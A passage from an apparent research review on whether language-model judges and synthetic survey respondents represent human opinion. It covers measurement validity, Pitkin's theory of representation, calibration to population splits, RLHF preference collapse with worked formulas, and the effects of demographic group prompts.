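Each of these rules needs reliable information about what people think. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly assumed, without showing, that judge models are proxies for human judgment. Researchers usually check judge models against human ratings, but this is good evidence only if the ratings measure the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues find that researchers often collect these ratings with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

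Their main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries often used to validate judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, meaning well-written, grammatical sentences. Researchers who tested judges against those ratings had the judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One prompt described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. When a judge's scores correlate with the raters' under such different instructions, it is hard to know what the two sets of scores have in common.

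"Human judgment" also depends on whom the researchers hire. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on pairs of chatbot replies. Even where the raters within each pool agreed with one another, the two pools preferred opposite replies in 9.2% of 2,885 comparisons. These differences largely cancelled out when Jha used the ratings to rank six models, and the two rankings were the same. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. The choice of raters may therefore matter much more for the label on a single comment than for a short ranking.

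The design of a validation test can also favour the majority. In *AltRA-Test*'s simulation, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of raters usually passed a test against all raters combined, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did.

GPT-4o matched human labels closely on some of the tasks that Bavaresco and colleagues tested and hardly at all on others, so the measurement critique is too strong if it means that nobody has shown agreement on any task. Human panels are also a weak alternative if their ratings are as inconsistent as the critique says. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, compared 54 judges with three raters per text and acknowledges that its North American raters may reflect their own culture.

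*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns the critique into 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge. Agreement scores cannot answer several of these questions, including whose values the criteria reflect and whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all.

### Why accurate prediction is not representation

An AI judge that predicted everyone's answers perfectly might still not represent them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of what it means to represent people (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*). On the formalistic view, a representative must be authorised, for example by an election, and accountable to the people represented, who might be able to vote the representative out. On the descriptive view, the representative resembles those people.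 On the symbolic view, they accept the representative as standing for them, and on the substantive view, the representative acts in their interests.

A judge whose answers match the public's comes closest to descriptive representation. On the formalistic view, it doesn't represent the people whose comments it labels, because they did not choose it and usually can't remove it. Letting them choose it wouldn't be enough either, because the formalistic view sets no standard for how well a representative behaves. A community could vote to adopt a judge that misreads half its members.

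On the substantive view, matching people's answers may be the wrong test. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually assess AI representatives as delegates, by how accurately they reflect how people would vote. A trustee acts in people's best interests, even against their immediate preferences. For example, a trustee judge might label a health myth as harmful even though most readers like it. Such a judge would need more accountability than a delegate, because its disagreement with the public could reflect either good judgment or error.

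In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) apply Pitkin's ideas to proposals for replacing human participants with models. They reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products. The proposed benefits were more speed or scale (14 of the 16), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight), and protecting people from harm (six). Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously and accept that better models may overcome many of the current inaccuracies. Their main objection, which would apply even if the models were perfectly accurate, is that replacing participants takes away their power and gives developers control. People who take part in a project can withhold their data, drop out, complain, or report the project to a regulator or a journalist.

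How much power people lose to an AI judge depends on whom it replaces. Paid raters who choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" can quit, but they have little say over the question or what the platform does with their answers, and the groups they belong to didn't choose them as representatives. Replacing a panel of these raters takes away much less power than replacing a consultation in which community members help write the rules.

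A cheap estimate can also include people whom nobody would otherwise ask. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that adding models' predictions to random samples below 30% gave more accurate estimates of collective preferences than the samples alone. But the predictions were more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated people. If groups that rarely take part in surveys are also harder to predict, an estimate may represent them least accurately.

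According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that it may be permissible for unelected outsiders to speak for a group when speaking would burden the group's own members or expose them to serious harm, or when the members ask them to. Reading thousands of abusive comments about one's own group is such a burden, so there is a case for having an AI judge do some of it. Salkin also expects informal representatives to consult the group, explain what they do and welcome criticism. A model can't take on these duties, so they fall to the company that uses it. The company could show members of the group the judge's estimates of their views, let them correct those estimates, and give them a way to appeal its verdicts.

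## Does a model's confidence match the share of people who agree?

Under the crowdsourcing argument, a model's probability should match the share of people who agree. If a judge model gives "offensive" a probability of 38%, about 38% of people should find the comment offensive. Researchers call this calibration, but they more often use the word to mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The two standards can conflict. If 60% of people believe a false statement, a model calibrated to public opinion should give "true" a probability of 60%, while one calibrated to the truth should give it a very low probability.

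Testing whether a model's confidence matches the share of people who agree requires many people's answers to the same questions. Studies that compare confidence with accuracy don't settle this, and their results are mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), post-training worsened calibration in five of eight models and improved it in the other three.

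### 4,407 everyday statements

Nguyen and colleagues had 2,046 US residents rate 50 statements each, which gave about 23 ratings per statement. The statements came from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, AI datasets and online volunteers. The residents and the 35 models answered the same two questions: whether they agreed with a statement, and whether most other people would.

The researchers first scored each model as if it were another respondent. They measured how often its own answer matched the majority's and how often it correctly predicted the majority's answer, then took the square root of the product. Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored highest of the models at 82.3%, better than 64.5% of the people. But 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person, and Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of people. The comparison favored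 people because other people had set the majority answer, but another scoring method designed to address this gave similar results.

Models' ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, did not correlate significantly with how well the models matched the majority.

The second test bears directly on the crowdsourcing argument. Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. They then gave every statement a score in both the human and the imaginary population. If d is the share who agree with the statement and a is the share who correctly predict the majority's answer, the score is

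m = √(c × a), where c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

The value of c is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so c is 0.73, a is 0.95 and m is 0.83. GPT-3.5 assigned a 95% probability to agreeing but only 40% to others agreeing, so its m is 0.60.

The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. GPT-3.5 reached 0.33 and the newer GPT-4o only 0.13. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60. A regression that combined all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores.

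A perfect model could do much better than 0.60, because the scores in each half were noisy, with only about 12 people per statement. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate reliability, implies that two full samples would correlate at about 2 × 0.60/(1 + 0.60) = 0.75. A model that predicted the true scores exactly would then correlate with the full sample at about √0.75 = 0.87. By the same rough reasoning, the 35 models together captured about half of the explainable variation (0.36/0.75).

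The score m measures how united people are, whichever side they take, so a statement that everyone rejects can score as high as one that everyone accepts. A low correlation therefore mostly means that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which statements divide people. The model can still get the majority answer right. Errors in the second answer also lower the correlation, as they did for GPT-3.5 in the example.

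Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if people were nearly unanimous about almost everything. Falcon-180B and Flan-T5-XXL, two of the models that matched people best, spread their scores more evenly. Both are now very old, as are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study.

### Newer tests

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. It compares 45 models' predictions with the distribution of human answers. It measures error by total variation distance (TVD), which for two possible answers is the gap between the predicted and true percentages. It then converts this error to a score, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than spreading probability evenly over the options.

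Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better. Extra reasoning made little difference, raising the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by 1.2 points and lowering Claude's by 1.3.

The benefit of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly spread). Where people nearly agreed, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered the score. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76/24. The 62/38 split in the invented population from earlier sections has an entropy of 0.96, which is in the range where post-training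 lowered the score.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages, because each type did better that way. Part of the difference between the two types may come from this change of method.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used both methods on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 59 of the Pew Research Center's questions about the economy. They first had each model answer many times in its own words, usually in the role of a member of some group, and counted the answers. The base models' average TVD was between 0.25 and 0.27, and the tuned models' was between 0.37 and 0.46. Spreading the probability evenly across the answer options would have given 0.27. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the tuned models improved to between 0.19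 and 0.29, and two of the three beat their base versions. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only this way, reached 0.14.

So a tuned model's answers can fail to show what it has learned about how people divide. Newer models still seem to have this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the results of social science experiments. All three distorted the distribution of human answers more than a much smaller Qwen model did, and on one experiment each gave answers with no variation. The paper's purpose is to present a competing model, Chiron, so someone without a stake in the comparison needs to repeat it.

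In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated European survey percentages with a total variation distance of only about 0.06. But the models apparently had national figures to start from, so we can infer little from this result about their confidence without such figures.

### How 62% can become 99%

Post-training on preferences can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. For example, suppose 62% of the raters who supply the preferences prefer the answer "not offensive" (A) and 38% prefer "offensive" (B), the same split as in the invented population.

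Developers first fit a reward model to these choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the rewards r of the two answers to the share of raters who prefer A:

share preferring A = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A share of 0.62 gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. Up to this point, the reward model represents the split accurately.

Developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let p be the probability that the trained model gives answer A, and p₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. Training maximises

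p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (r_A − r_B)/β

Training multiplies the starting odds of the majority view by (0.62/0.38)^(1/β). If the model starts undecided, a β of 1 gives odds of 0.62 to 0.38, which match the split among people. With a β of 0.1, the odds become about 134 to 1, and the view held by 38% of people gets a probability of 0.7%. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

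The starting model matters as well. The table shows the trained model's probability for the majority answer when 62% of raters prefer it.

| Starting probability of the majority answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 97% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 57% |

The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the best possible result, though real training stops before that point. It also assumes that raters compare these two verdicts directly. Most preference data instead compare longer replies, and raters may choose the clearer or more polite one whatever its verdict. They might also prefer a reply that acknowledges both views to either verdict alone. The formula therefore shows how the method handles disagreement in its training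 data, but is less informative about how a particular judge will answer on a particular comment.

If the formula holds, confidence becomes a poor guide to which comments divide people. A platform might send a comment to a human moderator whenever the judge's confidence is below 90%. With a β of 0.1 and an undecided starting model, confidence falls that low only when opinion is split more evenly than about 55/45, so a 62/38 comment would skip human review just as a 95/5 one would.

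Training also amplifies the majority view among the raters, who may differ from the public. Suppose 70% of group B find the comment offensive, and group B makes up 60% of the raters but only 20% of the population. Then 54% of the raters prefer "offensive", and a model trained with a β of 0.1 gives that answer with 83% probability, although only 38% of the public agrees.

### What causes the collapse

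Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually ignores minority preferences. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above.) They emphasise that the starting model affects the result. Even when β is 1, as the table shows, the trained model matches the split among raters only if the starting model was undecided. If the starting model gives one answer almost no chance, training may never bring that answer back, however many raters prefer it.

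In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small, now obsolete models, the starting model usually gave one of two random replies a vastly higher probability than the other. The reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect the starting model's lopsided probabilities are partly due to differences in length, since each extra word makes a reply less probable. A judge that answers with a single letter would avoid this length effect.

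Slocum and colleagues also blame the penalty, but because a single weight controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the goal of maximising the average reward, which the penalty only restrains. With no penalty, a model should always give the answer with the higher reward, even if raters preferred it by only 51% to 49%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes it to the combination of reward, starting model and penalty, which under common settings defines a target that is itself concentrated.

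These accounts are all compatible with the formula above, where a large reward difference relative to β and a lopsided starting model can each produce near-certainty. They differ mainly over which part to change. Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, α, so that the odds become (p₀/(1 − p₀))^(β/α) × (0.62/0.38)^(1/α). With α at 1 and β at 0.1, even a model that starts with 20% on the majority answer ends at 59%, close to the raters' 62%.

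Developers have a reason not to go that far. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best at an intermediate setting, because text quality suffered when they pushed variety too high. They note that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this may be random error. If so, favouring the majority removes noise, as a majority vote among raters does, but the training method cannot distinguish a careless choice from a considered minority view.

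Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because narrowing also appears without it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. It also described the 70/30 split correctly when asked.

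They ran similar tests on base models and their tuned versions, with five stated targets such as a fair coin. The average TVD from the target was 0.20 for the base version of Mistral 7B and 0.45 for the tuned version, which Mistral describes as having learned from example responses with no reinforcement learning from feedback. For the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance from target |
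|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example responses | 0.32 |
| After training on preference pairs | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.44 |

The preference stage accounted for less than half of the total increase. Jang and colleagues note that the stages build on one another, so the table can't show what each would do alone. However, additional training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions more tokens of pretraining, mostly for coding, followed the targets slightly better than the original base model, while the instruction-tuned version did much worse.

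These tests used stated percentages, so they measure whether a model can vary its answers on request. A model could fail them and still have well-calibrated probabilities on opinions. But the narrowing matches the near-unanimous answers that Santurkar and colleagues got from an early tuned OpenAI model.

### Reading the mean or the top answer

A developer can recover some of the detail lost in a judge's verdict by reading its probabilities instead. Suppose a judge gives "offensive" a probability of 45% when 38% of people choose that label. Its verdict is "not offensive", which counts as 0% and has a squared error of 0.144, while the 45% probability has a squared error of 0.005. But if post-training has pushed the probability down to 0.7%, the squared error is 0.139, so using the probability instead of the verdict barely reduces the error.

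Wang and colleagues measured the gain on real preferences, using 1,814 pairs of chatbot replies from the MT-Bench dataset. They excluded pairs on which the human raters disagreed, more than a third of the total, when calculating accuracy, but kept all the pairs when calculating squared error. The squared error compares the judge's preference with the average of the human votes, so a judge minimises it by predicting the exact share of people who prefer each reply.

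GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. Comparing the most likely score for each reply gave a squared error of 0.145, while comparing the means of the score distributions gave 0.097. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using the means reduced the error from 0.142 to 0.104. Much of the improvement came from pairs whose most likely scores were equal. On a second dataset, GPT-4o gave such ties 17% of the time, and in 72% of those cases the reply with the higher mean was the one humans preferred.

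Written reasoning works against this because it narrows the spread of a judge's scores, as an earlier section described. Wang and colleagues suggest that once a judge has written out one line of reasoning, its final probabilities reflect only the verdict that follows from it. Without explanations, the accuracy of Llama's means on the second dataset rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, because the means could use information that the explanations had removed. The accuracy of its top scores rose only from 69.6% to 72.2%.

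Reasoning sometimes helps. Most small judges did better with an explanation when they chose directly between two replies instead of scoring them, and one dropped from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench without one. Sampling several explanations and averaging the verdicts might keep this benefit and restore some of the spread, but Wang and colleagues used only one explanation per judgment.

### Questions without consensus

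The role a model plays also changes how decisive it is. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions that people disagree on or that have no known answer. The questions cover matters of taste (such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music), moral dilemmas, social norms and unsolved scientific problems. Where human answers were available, the researchers generally kept only questions on which at most 70% of people gave the same answer.

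Five models first answered the questions, with the option to call a question debatable. Each model then judged two short texts that argued for opposite answers, both written by another copy of the same model. In one version, the judge compared the texts and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored each text from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie.

The models were often neutral when they answered questions, but much less often when they compared texts. The share of neutral results fell for all five models in all seven categories of question, and on questions of taste it fell by 72 to 96 percentage points, depending on the model. When the models scored texts separately, neutrality rose in eight of the 35 combinations of model and category. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounted for four of those eight, including a rise of 62 points on ambiguous stories where the model had to pick the more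 likely explanation.

Part of the difference comes from the task. A judge that compares two texts may prefer the better argument without favouring its conclusion, and Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges took the quality of reasoning and presentation into account. When GPT-4o scored bare answers such as "yes" and "no", it gave both very low marks, and neutrality became extreme. They also found that GPT-4o seldom stayed neutral as an answerer unless the prompt offered that option, so its neutrality depends partly on which answers are available.

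A judge that always declares a tie can also misrepresent the public. If people split 62/38, for example, most of them take a side. Radharapu and colleagues compared the judges' choices with people's answers on the moral, causal and linguistic questions, for which they had human data. Judges that took the same side more consistently were further from the distribution of human answers. This result is better evidence of a mismatch than the fall in neutrality.

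A model that calls a question debatable in conversation may still consistently favor one side when it grades another model's replies. Developers who see its balanced answers may therefore trust it too much as a judge.

### Do models favour the most common answer?

Researchers often describe this as a bias towards the majority answer. The preference calculation supports that description when the raters resemble the public. SimBench also supports it, because post-training helped most on questions that people answered almost unanimously. A judge with this bias would reliably give the majority answer and would fail only to show how large the majority is.

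But a model can consistently give one answer without it being the public's most common choice. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of runs. Five other model families each had their own most common answer, including 73, 47 and 1. If all of them were reproducing the most common human choice, they should have given the same number most often.

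The public's answer may also conflict with what developers train a model to express. On questions about conspiracy theories and manipulating other people, many respondents give answers that a well-behaved assistant would avoid, and even the best models in SimBench often did worse than if they had given every answer equal probability. They did equally badly at predicting how funny people find jokes. Judges can be far from the public on ordinary material too. Occhipinti and colleagues' judges rated workplace emails much less polite than any racial group did.

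## Can a judge be told to answer for a particular group?

If a default judge agrees more with some groups than with others, a developer can try telling it which group to answer for. A company that runs a forum for older women, for example, could tell its judge to rate each comment as a woman in her sixties would. An instruction like this is a group prompt, and it takes one extra line of text. It can work only if the model has learned how that group's judgments differ from other people's and the instruction brings out this knowledge instead of a stereotype.

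### What group prompts did to 23 judges

To test the remedy, Occhipinti and colleagues gave their 23 judges the same questions as before but added a profile, such as "you are White" or "you are 35 to 39 years old". Each profile named one or two traits out of gender, age, race and education. They compared the judge's answers with and without the profile to the same group's ratings of the same text and calculated the change in the similarity score:

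Δs = s(with group prompt) − s(without it)

A positive value means that the prompt moved the judge closer to the group it named.

Group prompts helped 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average across the pool. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The gain for base models has limited practical value, because on average a base model with a group prompt still matches the group less closely than an instruction-tuned model without one. Larger models didn't benefit more than smaller ones.

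The prompts had an average effect close to zero on instruction-tuned judges because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. They brought judges closer to White raters, men, and raters with a college degree or only a high school education, but further from Black raters, Asian raters, women, and raters with graduate degrees. The largest decline was for Black raters, at −0.033.

Most of the loss was on offensiveness, where the change was −0.074 for Black raters, −0.035 for both Asian raters and women, and −0.087 for Black women. A loss of 0.087 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the judge's probability one step further from the group's ratings. On intimacy, only Black raters had a reliable loss (−0.018), and on politeness no minority group had a loss.

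The losses don't seem to depend on the wording. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the test with a short interview in which the judge described itself in the first person. This made the results for instruction-tuned models worse by 0.020 on average, enough to turn the effect negative for all 16 groups. Chance in the choice of raters doesn't explain the losses either. When the researchers resampled the raters and the judges, the 95% interval for the loss among Black women ran from 0.051 to 0.132. But the tests cover only three rating tasks, all in English.

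### Why the prompts missed

If a judge starts from the average of all raters, a good group prompt should shift its ratings by the amount the group differs from that average. The table compares these real differences with the shifts in the instruction-tuned judges' ratings. Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from prompt | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from prompt |
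|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the prompt made judges exaggerate the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the prompt made judges rate comments as if women were much more easily offended. Asian raters found the emails less polite than other people did, but the prompt made judges rate the emails as more polite.

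Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. For Black men, the prompt moved the judges' offensiveness ratings by 0.063, very close to the real difference of 0.061. The judges still ended up further from Black men's ratings than before, probably because they didn't start from the average.

Black raters' average is 0.052 higher than the average of all raters, and telling the judge to answer as a Black rater raises its ratings by 0.080. If the judge's default ratings are higher than the average of all raters by an amount b, its distance from Black raters' average is |b − 0.052| before the prompt and |b + 0.028| after it. The second distance is larger whenever b is more than 0.012. So the prompt moves a judge whose default ratings are already slightly too high further from Black raters' average, even though Black raters do give higher ratings.

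Results across judges and profiles fit this account. On offensiveness, the more a prompt raised a judge's ratings, the less they matched the group's (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, larger increases went with a better match (0.75), because default judges rated emails as far less polite than people did and almost any increase helped. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A group prompt can therefore improve a judge's score even if it gives the judge no accurate information about the group.

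The angry Reddit comment about abortion laws from an earlier section is an example. Four men and four women rated it, and each group averaged 2.5 out of 5, while Llama 3.1 70B's default average was 3.47. When told it was a man, the model averaged 2.45, and its similarity to the men's ratings rose from 0.76 to 0.91. When told it was a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and averaged 1.20. Two of the women chose that option, but one chose "very offensive". The low average may reflect an assumption that all women would approve of the comment, which defends women's right to decide about their own bodies. The model's similarity to the women's ratings still rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, although its average moved further from theirs.

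### Pew's synthetic respondents

Survey researchers have tested a similar remedy with synthetic respondents. The simplest kind has a profile of a few demographic traits, while a digital twin has a richer profile taken from one real person's records. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes digital twins as a particularly promising approach.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which compared digital twins with Pew's own polls. It found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, describes what is probably the same experiment. That experiment covered nearly 300 questions from three recent questionnaires given to the American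 Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of respondents, and the synthetic percentages were wrong by about 12 percentage points on average.

Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* also found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors could have the same cause. In the invented population from earlier sections, 30% of group A and 70% of group B find a comment offensive. Suppose a model has learned both figures correctly, but each synthetic respondent gives the most likely answer for its group. Then nobody in group A calls the comment offensive and everybody in group B does. Each group is unanimous, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 100. The overall figure would be 20%, group B's share of the population, instead of the correct 38%.

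Pew's work depends on interviewing people, so it has a stake in the outcome, but others have found similar errors. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) simulated American voters in the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Claude's overall error was never more than 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. The models exaggerated the differences between men and women, and between people with different levels of education. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, so an accurate overall result is little evidence that the results for each group are accurate. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* had found the same weakness in ChatGPT, which matched American survey participants much better on average opinions than on how opinions varied with demographic traits.

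Models don't always exaggerate differences between groups. On climate change, *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that they overestimated concern among less concerned groups and underestimated it among more concerned groups. Their answers also showed the same gender gap in every racial group, which was right for White and Hispanic Americans but wrong for Black Americans. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they preserved differences in groups' circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. A developer therefore can't correct group answers by shrinking every difference by a fixed fraction.

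### Worse than ignoring the group

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for other groups.

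This baseline is a useful comparison because it contains no information about any group, and the only reason to name a group in a prompt is to capture what the average leaves out. The average is a crude estimate for a group with distinctive views. In the invented population, the overall figure of 38% is off by 8 points for group A and by 32 points for group B. By the formula from the section on broadly trained models, it is as accurate as an estimate from about 33 raters in group A (0.21/0.08²) but only about two in group B (0.21/0.32²).

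The comparison gives the baseline one advantage, since it uses the survey's real average and the model has to estimate it. Suppose a group's true share is m + d, where m is the overall share and d is the group's difference from it. The baseline's error is d, while the model's error combines its errors in estimating m and d. A model that estimated every d perfectly but was off by 12 points on m would still do worse than the baseline for every group within 12 points of the average.

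A general error of this kind can't explain some of Ratto's other findings. The models rarely got right which groups differed most. They understated the differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. On certain questions, they showed no difference between groups that had actually reported different access to services.

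*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested a way to separate a model's general error from its error about a particular group. The researchers asked a model about both the group and the whole population, then added the difference between its answers to the real overall result. This cancels any error that is the same in both answers. For example, suppose a model overestimates how many people find a comment offensive and answers 58% for everyone, 51% for group A and 85% for group B. The method would put group A 7 points below the real overall figure and group B 27 points above it.

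| Estimate | Group A (true share 30%) | Group B (true share 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real overall average | 38% | 38% |
| Model's own group estimate | 51% | 85% |
| Real average plus the model's difference | 31% | 65% |

The model's own estimate loses to the average for group A, but its difference improves on the average for both groups.

The method worked for political parties. Over 113 new poll questions, the overall result alone was as informative about a party's supporters as interviewing 11 of them. Adding the difference that a GPT or Claude model estimated between the party and the public raised this to between 14 and 65, even when the researchers asked about the two in separate conversations, which weakened the method. Parties are an easy case because their supporters hold very different views, which are widely reported. For 20 demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey,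 a long-running American study, the overall result alone was already as informative as interviewing 36 people from the group, which leaves less room for improvement.

The same arithmetic gives mixed results for judges. The calculation starts with the human average on each of Occhipinti and colleagues' three tasks and adds the shift that each group prompt caused in instruction-tuned judges. Across the three racial groups and two genders, this brings the estimate closer to the group's real average in six of 15 cases, including all three tasks for Black raters. So the judges' shifts reflected something about how Black raters differ, but the direct prompt didn't show this because the judges' ratings were already off before a group was named.

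### Adding a person's own answers

Models predict a person's answers better when given more than a few demographic traits. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* cites a 2026 study in which adding material from surveys and interviews raised accuracy on unseen General Social Survey questions from 60.4% to 72.8%. When people answer the same questions twice, they give the same answer only 79.5% of the time, so the extra material closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own consistency (12.4 of 19.1 points). Gallup is now testing AI agents built from in-depth interviews with members of its American panel.

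The overall record is more mixed. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues reviewed 211 papers on how well models represent demographic groups and found that 29% reached positive conclusions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

Predicting individuals better doesn't always mean predicting the group better either. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that these prompt changes can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate. On one question, the three models placed between 56% and 86% of respondents in the middle category, which 38% of real respondents chose. A model can match more individuals by giving everyone the safest answer. In *Necessary for What?*,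 comparisons between groups improved only when the model had the respondent's own record. Even then, the differences it produced depended more on the demographic label than on the person.

Most of this work concerns surveys, but *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on judging. In the study, 32 trained raters compared pairs of chatbot replies, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. For each pair, they picked the reply they preferred or chose "neutral". They then watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. Each rater rated 100 pairs per task. The researchers used 40 of these as a pool of examples and tested the AI judges on the other 60.

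Without examples, four judge models correctly predicted a rater's choice an average of 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. With between one and eight of the rater's past judgments in the prompt, the averages rose to 48.0% and 51.0%. The best setup that worked on both tasks gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, eight past judgments with the rater's spoken reasons. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. He and colleagues tried 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information for each task, so choosing the best one probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

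Some of the improvement clearly came from information specific to the rater, because examples from that rater worked better than examples from other raters, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The rater's reasons helped more than their choices alone, while logs of what the rater had clicked and read generally made predictions worse. Collecting the reasons took about five times as long per item as collecting the logs.

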